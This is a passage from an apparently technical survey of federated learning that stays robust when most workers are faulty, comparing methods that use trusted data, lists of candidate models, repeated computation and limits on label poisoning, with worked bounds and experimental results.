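where β controls how quickly old weights fade. If no gradient lowers the trial loss, every worker gets an equal share. Finally, the server takes a weighted step that leaves out any gradient whose drop was not positive.

Suppose the trial loss is θ²/2, the model is at θ = 1 and the step size is 0.1. An honest worker sends 1, and two faulty workers send −1 and 0.2. The trial loss drops by 0.095, −0.105 and 0.020 respectively, so the shares are 83%, 0% and 17%. If all the weights start at one third and β = 0.5, they become 0.58, 0.17 and 0.25. The worker that sent −1 keeps some of its earlier weight, but the server leaves its gradient out of this round. The combined gradient is 0.58 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.63, which has the correct sign even though two of the three workers are faulty.

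The server uses the old weights because an honest gradient from a small batch can raise the trial loss by chance. Without them, an honest worker would lose all its influence after one unlucky batch. But they also let a worker that behaves well and then attacks keep its weight, so the server still needs the check on each round's drop in trial loss.

BANT's guarantee requires a convex trial loss. If several steps each lower a convex loss, so does any weighted average of them. This can fail on a non-convex loss. For instance, a step to the left and a longer step to the right from the top of a ridge may both go downhill, while a weighted average of them lands back on the ridge.

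### AutoBANT: choosing weights by optimization

AutoBANT avoids this problem by testing the combined step instead of the individual ones. In each round, the server searches for nonnegative weights, adding up to 1, that minimize

Q̂(θ − γ Σ wᵢgᵢ).

One option is to weight the honest workers equally and give the rest zero weight. Even without knowing which workers are honest, the best weights must lower the trial loss at least as much as this option does. This holds for any smooth loss, convex or not.

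The table compares the bounds on the average squared gradient after T rounds. Δ₀ is the excess trial loss at the start, ζ is the error from having a small trusted dataset, and η is the error in solving for the weights.

| Part of the bound | BANT, convex loss | AutoBANT, non-convex loss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance still to go | 4Δ₀/(γT) · n/(β(n − f)) | 4Δ₀/(γT) |
| Noise | 6Lγσ² | 6Lγσ²/(n − f) |
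| Differences in data | 3G² | 3G² |
| Small trusted dataset | 4ζ | 2ζ |
| Inexact weights | none | 4η/γ |

With eight of ten workers faulty and β = 0.5, the factor n/(β(n − f)) is 10, so BANT needs ten times as many rounds to shrink the first term of its bound to the same size. Faulty workers can slow training by sending gradients that lower the trial loss only slightly, which earns them weight without helping much. But the n/(n − f) part of the factor is pessimistic. If each honest gradient lowers the trial loss by 1, the eight faulty workers do the most damage by lowering it by about 0.31 each. The weighted average drop is then 0.62, whereas the bound allows for 0.2.

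AutoBANT has no such factor, and averaging over the honest workers reduces its noise. But it does have the term 4η/γ, which grows as the step size γ shrinks. Longer runs use smaller steps to control noise, so they also need more accurate weights (a smaller η), and the work of finding them grows as 1/η².

The 3G² term does not shrink with more rounds or more trusted data. G comes from a stricter version of (G,B)-dissimilarity, in which every honest worker must meet the limit individually, and B² must be at most 1/12. This is a demanding condition, since B² was 2 in the example where a quarter of the workers created a tie.

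The paper gives ζ as proportional to 1/M, ignoring logarithms, but this omits a factor of d that appears in the proof. One experiment trained ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, and gave the server 500 trusted images. The ratio d/M is then about 22,000, which is too large for the bound to give a useful guarantee.

In practice, small datasets worked much better than this suggests. On CIFAR-10, BANT was stable with only 100 trusted images. AutoBANT failed to converge with 100 and was unsteady with up to 200, probably because its search for the best weights can overfit a small sample.

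### The objection to Zeno's proof

Molodtsov and colleagues argue that Zeno's convergence proof contains a mistake. Zeno draws a new sample of trusted data each round, and the proof assumes that the updated model's trial loss on this sample equals its true loss on average. That would be correct if the model were chosen without using the sample, but the server uses the same sample to choose the update, so the trial loss will tend to be lower than the true loss.

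For example, suppose ten workers send useless gradients that leave the true loss unchanged. If sampling error makes each measured drop in loss vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of the ten will appear to lower the loss by about 0.015 on average. A proof that counts this apparent drop as progress would wrongly conclude that training is reducing the true loss.

The objection seems right, but it shows only a gap in the proof, not that Zeno fails. Molodtsov and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping one trusted dataset and bounding the gap between the trial gradient and the true gradient at every possible model at once, which is where ζ comes from.

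### Five hospitals

Their most realistic test used private heart recordings from five hospitals, each with 10,000 to 20,000 records. The server had 100 trusted recordings from PTB-XL, a public dataset collected elsewhere. The table gives F1 scores for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. In the 80% attack, four of the five hospitals sent the honest average multiplied by −0.5.

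| Method | No attack | Flipped labels, 60% | Random gradients, 60% | Reversed average, 80% | Baruch and colleagues' attack, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| FLTrust | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Zeno, dropping two | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Zeno, dropping three | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| BANT | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
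| AutoBANT | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

BANT worked under every attack, including the one that left a single honest hospital. AutoBANT has a stronger theoretical guarantee but did worse than BANT under three of the four attacks, and did badly with flipped labels. Molodtsov and colleagues attribute some of its instability to its solver, which gives faulty workers small weights instead of zero.

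In the 80% attack, BANT and AutoBANT also did well on the other three heart conditions in the study. Their G-mean, the square root of sensitivity times specificity, ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, close to the range for plain averaging without an attack.

The main comparison sets Zeno to drop two hospitals, which is too few for most of the attacks. When Zeno drops three, it comes close to BANT and beats it in the 80% attack. Dropping three works even with four faulty hospitals, because the server keeps two gradients and, if one is honest, their average is (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25 times the honest gradient, which still points in the same direction. BANT's advantage over Zeno is therefore mainly that nobody has to guess how many workers to drop.

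The same arithmetic shows that a faulty majority is not always a severe test. If three of the five hospitals send the reversed average, the plain average is (2 − 1.5)/5 = 0.1 times the honest gradient, so it also points in the right direction. Plain averaging had an F1 score of 0.74 in that test. With four faulty hospitals, the plain average is −0.2 times the honest gradient, and the F1 score fell to 0.04.

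### Using trusted data only where the workers disagree

BANT uses trusted data to judge whole gradients, whereas Liu and colleagues (2026) use it to fill in only the parts of the gradient that the workers leave uncertain. If a fraction ρ of the workers is honest, attackers can make only about 1/ρ different gradients plausible. Five widely separated groups of gradients, for example, can differ along at most four directions, even in a model with a million parameters. In all other directions, the server can use the workers' average.

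Their "semi-verified" estimator works as follows:

1. The server discards extremely long gradients, then computes the mean of the rest and finds the p directions in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in all p directions is at least a threshold λ, it scores each gradient by its squared distance from the mean along those directions, measured in standard deviations. It removes gradients at random, with high scores the most likely to go, and returns to step 1.
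3. Once the variance in at least one of the p directions is below λ, it stops. It takes those p components of the gradient from the trusted data and all the others from the remaining workers' mean.

The last step is safe because low variance limits how far attackers can move the mean. If a fraction ρ of the remaining gradients is honest, and the mean of those honest gradients is a distance D from the overall mean in some direction, the variance in that direction is at least ρD². So if the variance is below λ, D² is below λ/ρ. The proof also has to show that the filter does not remove too many honest gradients.

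Let each worker hold N data points, and let σ² now be the largest variance of one example's gradient in any single direction. If the number of workers is at least of order d/ρ, the error in the estimated gradient is of order

(σ/√ρ)(1/√M + 1/√N).

The rate does not depend on the number of parameters. If attackers can see the honest gradients before choosing which workers to corrupt, 1/√N becomes 1/√(ρN), because they can corrupt the workers whose gradients would have balanced the rest. Liu and colleagues proved lower bounds of the same order for both cases, so no method can have a better rate in general. These bounds hold only when the trusted dataset is small compared with N log d.

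For strongly convex losses, the same rate applies to the distance between the trained model and the best one. The theory assumes that all workers sample from the same distribution as the trusted data, so it does not cover cases such as hospitals whose patients differ.

### Do the workers improve on the trusted data?

The server can always ignore the workers and train on its trusted data alone, and no worker can interfere with that. A method that tolerates any number of faulty workers is therefore useful only if it outperforms this baseline.

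BANT's and AutoBANT's theorems do not show an improvement over training on the trial data alone. At a stationary point of the trial loss, the gradient of the honest loss comes only from the small sample and the differences in data. Under the paper's assumptions, its squared length is at most about 2.4G² + 2.4ζ. This is lower than the error that remains in BANT's bound, 3G² + 4ζ, and similar to the error that remains in AutoBANT's. The theorems count the server as an honest worker, so they also cover the case in which every other worker is faulty. Training gains nothing from the workers in that case, so a guarantee that covers it cannot show an improvement.

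Liu and colleagues' theorem can show an improvement, but only in some settings. With n workers, it bounds the squared error in the gradient by

3pσ²/M + 7.5λ/ρ, where p > 8/ρ and λ > 32(σ²/N)(1 + 2d/(ρn)),

plus a term that quickly vanishes as n grows. The squared error with trusted data alone is at most dσ²/M. The table compares the two for 500 workers, 80% of them faulty, in units of σ²:

| Parameters, d | M = 50: trusted data alone | M = 50, N = 100: bound with workers | M = 50, N = 10,000: bound with workers | M = 5,000: trusted data alone | M = 5,000, N = 10,000: bound with workers |
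|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 19 | 2.6 | 0.004 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 2 | 38 | 2.8 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 254 | 4.9 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2,414 | 27 | 2 | 24 |

The workers have the better guarantee only when the trusted dataset is tiny, each worker has a lot of data, and the model has more than about 140 parameters. For large models, the number of trusted examples, M, must be below ρ²nN/480. This limit is about 4 when each worker has 100 data points and about 417 when each has 10,000.

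These bounds are probably very loose, although their rates match. For 100 parameters, 50 trusted examples and 100 data points per worker, the lower bound on any method's error is about 0.04, roughly a thousandth of the upper bound of 38.

Liu and colleagues got much better results than the bound suggests in experiments with exactly those numbers. They trained a linear regression with 500 workers, 80% of which sent either random vectors or their true gradients with the sign reversed. The new method did about as well as Zeno and the distance test with 20 parameters, better with 50, and better by a wider margin with 100. In that last case, the server's 50 examples gave only 50 equations for 100 unknowns, so the server could not have found the answer alone. The new method also did best at training a small neural network on handwritten digits with 50 trusted images.

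These results fall outside the theorem's conditions, so they do not confirm it. The experiments used p = 5 with 80% of workers faulty, while the theorem requires p above 40. The neural network had about 25,000 parameters, far more than the 500 workers could support in theory, and Zhao and Wan acknowledge in their preprint that the theory gives no useful bound in such cases. The attacks were also simple. Reversed gradients, for instance, create disagreement mainly along one direction, which p = 5 easily covers. An attack that spread its errors over dozens of directions would be a better test.

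Cao and colleagues found that using workers can produce a more accurate model than training on the server's trusted data alone, even when some workers are faulty. A digit classifier trained only on the server's 100 trusted images had an error rate of 21%. With FLTrust and 100 workers, 20 of them faulty, the error rate was 5% to 6%. The gain was large because the honest workers held hundreds of times as much data as the server.

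Molodtsov and colleagues did not report results for a model trained on trusted data alone. A model trained on only 100 heart recordings would probably have been much worse than BANT's. But PTB-XL contains more than 21,000 recordings, about as many as the largest hospital in the study. With four of the five hospitals faulty, training on all of PTB-XL might have been the better choice.

### Trusted data that does not match the task

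Trusted data from a different source can mislead the server even if every example is correct. Suppose the honest minimum is at 0 but the trusted data has its minimum at 3. Any model attackers propose between 0 and 6 will then score better on the trusted data than the honest workers' model at 0. A server that picks the better-scoring proposal could end up almost 6 from the right answer, while the trusted data alone would have left it only 3 away. Excess loss grows with the square of the distance, so it could be almost four times as high.

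Cao and colleagues measured the effect by filling more and more of FLTrust's root dataset with images of one digit. Workers had different mixes of digits, and 20% were faulty. The attack is the one designed for FLTrust:

| Share of one digit in the trusted data | Error without an attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5% | 6% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% |
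| 100% | 80% | 90% |

Moderate bias did little harm. At 80% bias, the model still looked usable when there was no attack but failed completely under one, so an operator who tested only without attacks would miss the problem.

Honest workers with unusual data may also be excluded. If the trusted recordings all come from adults, a children's hospital's updates may raise the trial loss, and BANT would leave them out. A test on ordinary examples also cannot reliably reveal a backdoor. FLTrust kept the success rate of one backdoor attack to 3% or less, but that attack relied on greatly enlarged updates, which FLTrust scales down.

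### Attackers who know the trusted data

Attackers who know the trusted data can recreate the tie. In the example with groups A and B, they could put their false minimum at 2e, exactly as far from e as the honest minimum is. In their preprint, Zhao and Wan describe the general case, in which half the workers reflect their gradients through the mean of the trusted data. The server then receives two mirror-image clusters, cannot tell which is honest, and can do no better than use the trusted data alone. Zhao and Wan therefore assume in their theorem that attackers know nothing about that data.

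This assumption is hard to ensure over a whole training run, because after the first round the model that the server broadcasts depends on the trusted data and so reveals something about it. Strictly, the assumption holds only if the server uses new trusted examples each round.

Molodtsov and colleagues' guarantee does not need this secrecy, because ζ covers every model the attackers could steer training towards. The drawback is that this coverage introduces the factor of d in ζ. In FLTrust's tests of the designed attack, the attackers also knew the server's update in full, so the results are more reassuring than those from tests in which attackers know less.

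### Privacy and cost

The operator must first obtain clean data. Cao and colleagues point out that Google had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to create such data, and that an operator could pay people to label a hundred images. Clean medical records are harder to obtain. The versions of Zeno and of Cao and Lai's method that handle workers with different data require the server to hold a representative sample of all the workers' data. Molodtsov and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of federated learning, which is to leave private data where it is. A public dataset avoids the privacy problem but is less likely to match the workers' data, and attackers can download it too.

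The server must also see each worker's update separately, so these methods do not work with the usual form of secure aggregation, a privacy technique that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

The amount of computation varies a lot between methods. FLTrust needs one extra update, plus a cosine for each worker. BANT evaluates the trial loss once per worker, so 10,000 workers and 500 trusted images would require five million predictions per round. In the hospital test without an attack, a round took 41 seconds with plain averaging, 46 with BANT and 62 with AutoBANT.

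AutoBANT spends most of its extra time finding each worker's weight, and running the solver for more steps does not always improve accuracy. In a CIFAR-10 test, increasing the number of steps from 15 to 60 raised accuracy from 57% to 83% and the time from 18 to 50 seconds. At 75 steps, accuracy fell to 72% because the solver put too much weight on a single worker.

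## Lists of models, repeated computation and limits on what faulty workers can do

Trusted data breaks the tie between groups A and B. A server without trusted data can return both models instead of choosing one. Charikar and colleagues study this approach, called list-decodable learning, which Balcan, Blum and Vempala introduced in 2008. A problem is (m, ε) list-decodable if an efficient algorithm can output at most m answers, at least one of which is within ε of the right one.

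When only a fraction ρ of the data is real, the best estimate of the mean on the list provably has an error of order σ/√ρ, ignoring logarithms. False data close to the real data can shift an estimate only a little, and false data far away forms a separate cluster, which gets its own entry on the list.

A list of candidate answers can partly replace trusted data, and vice versa. A server with m candidates needs only about log m trusted examples to pick a good one. A method that needs k trusted examples can instead produce a list by drawing groups of k examples from the untrusted data and treating each group as trusted. If 30% of the data is real (ρ = 0.3) and k = 3, a random group is entirely real 2.7% of the time, so 169 groups have a 99% chance of including at least one that is entirely real.

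### LiD-FL: training a list by voting

LiD-FL, the method of Liu, Shan and colleagues, applies this idea to training. The server holds no data and keeps a list of q models. In each round:

1. The server picks a model from the list and a worker, both at random, and sends the model to that worker.
2. The worker trains the model on its own data and returns an update.
3. The server adds the updated model to the list, which now has q + 1 models, and sends the whole list to every worker.
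4. Each honest worker votes for the model with the lowest loss on data it has set aside. Faulty workers vote as they like.
5. The server drops the model with the fewest votes.

Suppose 30 of 100 workers are honest, so ρ = 0.3, and all 30 vote for the same model. With q = 3, there are four candidates. To get the honest workers' choice dropped, the attackers would have to give each of the other three at least 30 votes. That takes 90 votes, but they have only 70. With q = 2, they could give the other two models 35 votes each, and the server would drop the honest workers' choice.

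In general, the least popular of q + 1 models gets at most n/(q + 1) votes. If the honest workers all vote for the same model, their ρn votes exceed this limit when q + 1 > 1/ρ, so the server keeps that model. The smallest such q is ⌊1/ρ⌋, which is also the number of equally plausible answers in the impossibility proof. If the honest workers split their votes between two good models, the server may drop one, but it keeps the other because it drops only one model per round.

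The convergence theorem assumes that all workers sample from the same distribution, that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, and that the server has a lower bound on ρ. For honest votes to be reliable, each honest worker's estimate of a model's loss must also be within η of the true value with probability at least p, where ρp^(q+1) > 1/(q + 1). For ρ = 0.3 and q = 3, p must be above 95.5%. The expected excess loss then falls to about q(4Lη + σ²)/(2μρ).

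Progress is slow because the proof relies on improvement only in rounds when the server happens to pick both the best model and an honest worker. This happens in about one round in ten with ρ = 0.3 and one in 100 with ρ = 0.1. In the latter case, every worker also has to download 11 models per round to vote.

The theorem also requires too few workers. Its proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance that too few honest workers vote for the best model. That bound depends on the square of their expected margin, but the published condition leaves out the square. With ρ = 0.3, q = 3, p = 0.99 and a 95% chance of success over 1,500 rounds, the published condition requires 135 workers, while the corrected condition requires about 1,060.

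The experiments used only 35 workers, so the theorem does not explain their results. Liu, Shan and colleagues trained logistic regression on FEMNIST and compared LiD-FL with the plain average, both kinds of median and an average of shortened updates. The table gives the lowest accuracy across six attacks:

| Faulty share | List size | LiD-FL | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 57% | 24% |
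| 60% | 2 | 55% | 2% |
| 80% | 5 | 49% | 1% |

A neural network on the same data reached at least 71% with 60% of workers faulty. Most of the figures reported for that network with 80% of workers faulty are identical to those with 60%, including the standard deviations, so they look like a copying error.

LiD-FL was less accurate than the other methods when the attack was weak. On CIFAR-10, with 60% of workers sending random noise, it reached 51%, while the others reached 57% to 63%. It uses only one worker's update per round, so it gains little from having many honest workers. In preliminary tests, replacing that update with the average of a cluster of similar updates generally helped.

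The attacks on the vote were also weak. In the main tests, every faulty worker voted for the worst model, which left few votes for the other models and made the honest workers' choice safer. Attackers who spread their votes evenly over the bad models would be more dangerous, especially if noisy validation divided the honest votes. In one test where faulty workers voted at random for any model except the best, accuracy fell from 72% to 60%.

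### Choosing from the list

The reported accuracy is that of whichever model on the final list does best on the workers' test data. It shows that the list contains a good model, but someone still has to identify it. The server cannot choose it by holding another vote, because most of the voters are faulty.

An honest worker can test each model on its own data and use the best one. This would suit hospitals that each want a model for their own patients. An operator that has to release a single model would need some trusted data, but only enough to compare a few finished models.

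An estimate selected from a list using trusted data can be no more accurate than the best candidate in the list. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier algorithms could produce only low-accuracy lists, so the estimates selected from them were inaccurate too.

### Giving the same gradient to several workers

A server that knows which data each worker should use can return a single model by checking the workers' computations, which removes another premise of the proof.

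*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) tolerates f faulty workers by having 2f + 1 workers compute each gradient. With 15 workers, two of them faulty, the server forms three groups of five and gives each group a third of the batch. All workers in a group should return the same vector, and even if both faulty workers are in one group, three of its five vectors are correct and identical. The server takes the most common vector from each group and adds them up. The sum is exactly what it would have been without faults, so any guarantee for ordinary training still applies, including for non-convex losses.

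The DRACO paper also proves that this kind of scheme needs at least 2f + 1 copies of each gradient for exact recovery. With 2f copies, f workers could report one value and f another, which recreates the tie for a single gradient. DRACO therefore needs an honest majority in every group, and since a group cannot have more than n workers, f must be below n/2. *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (2019), which also uses repeated computation, has the same limit.

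Repeating the computation slows training. With five faulty workers out of 45, each worker took 21 seconds per round to compute its gradients for a large image network, compared with 1.6 seconds in ordinary training. A whole round took about 68 seconds, compared with 30 for the plain average and 254 for the geometric median, which was slow to calculate.

### A server that recomputes disputed gradients

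The limit of one half disappears if the server can compute a few gradients itself. *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) uses only f + 1 copies of each gradient, which guarantees at least one honest worker per group.

Suppose three workers, two of them faulty, report the sum of the same eight gradients. If all three sums match, the sum is correct, because one of them came from an honest worker. If two workers disagree, the server asks both for the sum of the first four gradients. They must disagree about at least one half, so the server keeps halving the disputed part until it reaches a single gradient. It then computes that gradient itself and identifies at least one of the two workers as faulty. After at most two searches, all the remaining workers agree.

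The server can find one disputed gradient among a million by halving the set about 20 times. With nine faulty workers out of ten, the server would compute at most nine gradients per round, however large the dataset.

Larger groups reduce the server's work. If f workers are faulty and each group has at least u honest workers, the server needs to compute at most ⌊f/u⌋ gradients. With four faulty workers, that is four gradients for groups of five, two for groups of six and none for groups of nine, the group size DRACO uses. Hofmeister and colleagues proved that no scheme with this group structure can always succeed if the server computes fewer.

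A faulty majority removes the benefit of dividing up the data. Each group needs f + 1 workers, which is more than half of all the workers, so there can be only one group. Together, the workers then process no more data than one honest worker could alone. The server still does less work, but adding workers does not make training faster.

Random checks would avoid most of this duplication. If the server gave every worker different data and recomputed 1% of the answers, a worker that always sent wrong answers would have a 37% chance of going undetected for 100 rounds and a 0.004% chance for 1,000. But wrong answers would affect the model until the server caught the worker, so the server would also have to limit the length of updates or undo the affected rounds.

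### Checking an entire training run

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, apply a similar search to whole training runs. A client gives the same job to two or more providers. If their final models differ, a referee finds the dispute in two steps:

1. The providers send hashes (short digital fingerprints) of saved checkpoints. The referee finds the first pair that differs, and the providers rerun that segment with more frequent checkpoints until they reach a single training step.
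2. The providers send hashes for each operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee recomputes the first operation on which they disagree.

With 20 checkpoints at each level, a provider repeats less than 6% of the training during a dispute. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. It accepts the correct model if even one provider is honest, but accepts a wrong one if none is.

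Honest providers must produce exactly the same bits, or they will appear to disagree. Ordinary hardware does not ensure this, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added, and different chips use different orders. Arun and colleagues' software fixes the order, which made training and running a one-billion-parameter Llama model about 60% slower. They estimate that the whole process, including the duplicated training, takes less than ten times the computation of a single run.

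Cryptographic proofs let a provider show that it ran a program correctly without anyone repeating the work. *Game of Coding* (2026) notes that such proofs work even when most participants are adversarial, but that producing one can take more resources than the computation itself. Arun and colleagues put the overhead at a factor of at least 10,000 and cite a time of about 15 minutes to prove one training step.

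For some tasks, checking a result takes much less work than computing it. For example, a server can test whether C is the product of matrices A and B by checking whether A(Bv) = Cv for a random vector v, which takes far less work than multiplying A and B. *Supervised Distributed Computing* (Augustine, Hillebrandt and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a check would help. In its scheme, a supervisor assigns several workers to each task, one after another. Each new worker first asks earlier workers for their outputs and checks them, and does the task itself only if none is correct.

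This approach tolerates any fixed share of faulty workers below 100%, and honest workers perform each task only slightly more than once on average. An earlier version, for tasks arranged in a chain, was guaranteed to work only when the share of faulty workers was at most one twelfth. Both the tolerance and the low repetition depend on being able to check a task's result with little computation. Such checks are known for tasks including sorting and matrix multiplication, but Hofmeister and colleagues point out that checks for linear computations do not apply directly to the gradients of non-linear models.

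### When honest losses are redundant

Redundancy can also come from the workers' data. Gupta and Vaidya found the condition under which a server can recover the exact honest minimum, and called it 2f-redundancy. It requires that, for any n − f honest workers, minimizing the total loss of any n − 2f or more of them gives the same result as minimizing the total loss of all n − f.

Suppose ten workers are fitting a straight line, and up to three of them are faulty. Each honest worker holds a different point that lies exactly on the true line. Any four of these points determine the same line as all of them, so the condition holds. The server looks for a line that passes through seven of the ten reported points. At most three of those seven are false. The line therefore passes through at least four real points, so it must be the true one.

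The condition is both necessary and sufficient, and *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) applies it to workers that train without a server. The condition does not help with a faulty majority, because all the premises of the impossibility proof still hold. Five faulty workers out of ten could supply a false line of their own.

When fewer than half the workers are faulty, the condition allows an exact answer, but noise easily breaks the condition. If the honest points lie slightly off the line, different groups of four give slightly different lines, and the server can recover only an approximate answer. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) cites Gupta and Vaidya's view that such redundancy occurs naturally in many applications. However, Liu, Gupta and Vaidya later wrote that it holds in learning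 when all workers draw data from the same distribution, which is rare in practice.

### Workers that use false labels

Checking computations does not stop a worker from using false data, so group B in the ten-worker example could still create the tie. Training can work despite a faulty majority in this case only if something limits how far the false data can shift the gradients.

Suppose a faulty worker's gradient must lie within a distance A of the honest average. The two groups' gradients differ by z, so z is at most A, and the midpoint's excess loss, z²/8, is at most A²/8. A server that takes the plain average of the ten gradients ends up at this midpoint.

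In *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust Than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and Ling (2024) study workers that compute gradients correctly but have wrong labels, such as email users who mark spam as legitimate. They proved that such a limit exists for softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes. If the inputs are nonnegative, as pixel values are, A is 2√K times the length of the longest average input at any worker, where K is the number of classes.

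If f of n workers have false labels, the plain average of all gradients differs from the honest workers' average by f/n times the distance between the honest and faulty workers' averages. If A is an upper bound on that distance, the error is at most (f/n)A, even when most workers are faulty. When honest workers' data differ enough, A is about as large as the greatest difference between an honest gradient and the honest average. Peng and colleagues proved that in this case no rule can improve on the plain average by more than a constant factor, whatever the share of faulty workers.

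Robust rules can do worse than the plain average in this setting because they sometimes ignore honest workers. With ten poisoned workers out of 100, the plain average's squared error is at most 1% of A², while a rule that tolerates ten can have a squared error of 11% of the honest variance even without an attack. The plain average therefore has the better bound unless A² is more than about 11 times the honest variance.

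Peng and colleagues' experiments supported the theory, but with only about 10% of workers poisoned. The plain average can also do worse than other methods. In Tertulino and colleagues' simulation, it did far worse than the median when two hospitals reversed their labels. In Liu, Shan and colleagues' test of logistic regression, workers had similar data and 40% flipped their labels. Accuracy was 47% with the plain average, 52% with the geometric median and 56% with shortened updates. When 60% flipped their labels, accuracy with the plain average fell to 9%, so a model can be useless even when its error is bounded.

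The limit also depends on attackers changing only the labels. If they could also enlarge their inputs, for instance by multiplying every pixel value by 1,000, they could make A much larger.

### Poisoned data compared with arbitrary messages

*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* compares poisoned data with arbitrary messages when fewer than half the workers are faulty. Earlier work had found that both can cause about the same error on the honest workers' training data. That error depends on how far the aggregated vector is from the honest gradient in each round, and well-chosen false data can increase this distance as much as an arbitrary vector can.

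Poisoned data and arbitrary messages differ in how much they can affect a model's performance on new data. A model generalizes well if replacing one training example hardly changes its predictions, a property called stability. For convex losses and a rule that averages the most consistent n − f gradients, poisoned data worsens the stability bound by an amount proportional to f/(n − f). Arbitrary messages can worsen it by at least order √(f/(n − 2f)) once a third of the workers are faulty. With 15 workers, these expressions equal 0.5 and 1 if five are faulty, and 0.9 and 2.6 if seven are. As the faulty share approaches one half, the first expression approaches 1, while the second grows without limit as the number of workers increases.

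Arbitrary messages do more harm than poisoned data because attackers can react to what they see. In the paper's construction, they watch the honest gradients for the tiny change caused by replacing one example. If the change is absent, they send values that the rule accepts and that push the model one way. If they detect it, they send huge values that the rule rejects, and the model moves the other way. Workers with poisoned data cannot do this, because they must choose their data before training and then send its true gradients.

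In a simulation of this construction with 15 workers, the attack with arbitrary messages caused a larger generalization error than the worst poisoning attack for every number of faulty workers from one to seven. The proof of this gap covers only cases with five or more faulty workers.

An operator could restrict workers to the weaker kind of fault with zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that keep the data private. Each worker would commit to a dataset before training, then prove that its inputs are within an allowed range and that every update comes from that dataset. The proofs would not show that the data is true, so the server would still need a robust rule and an honest majority, or a limit like A that keeps the damage small.
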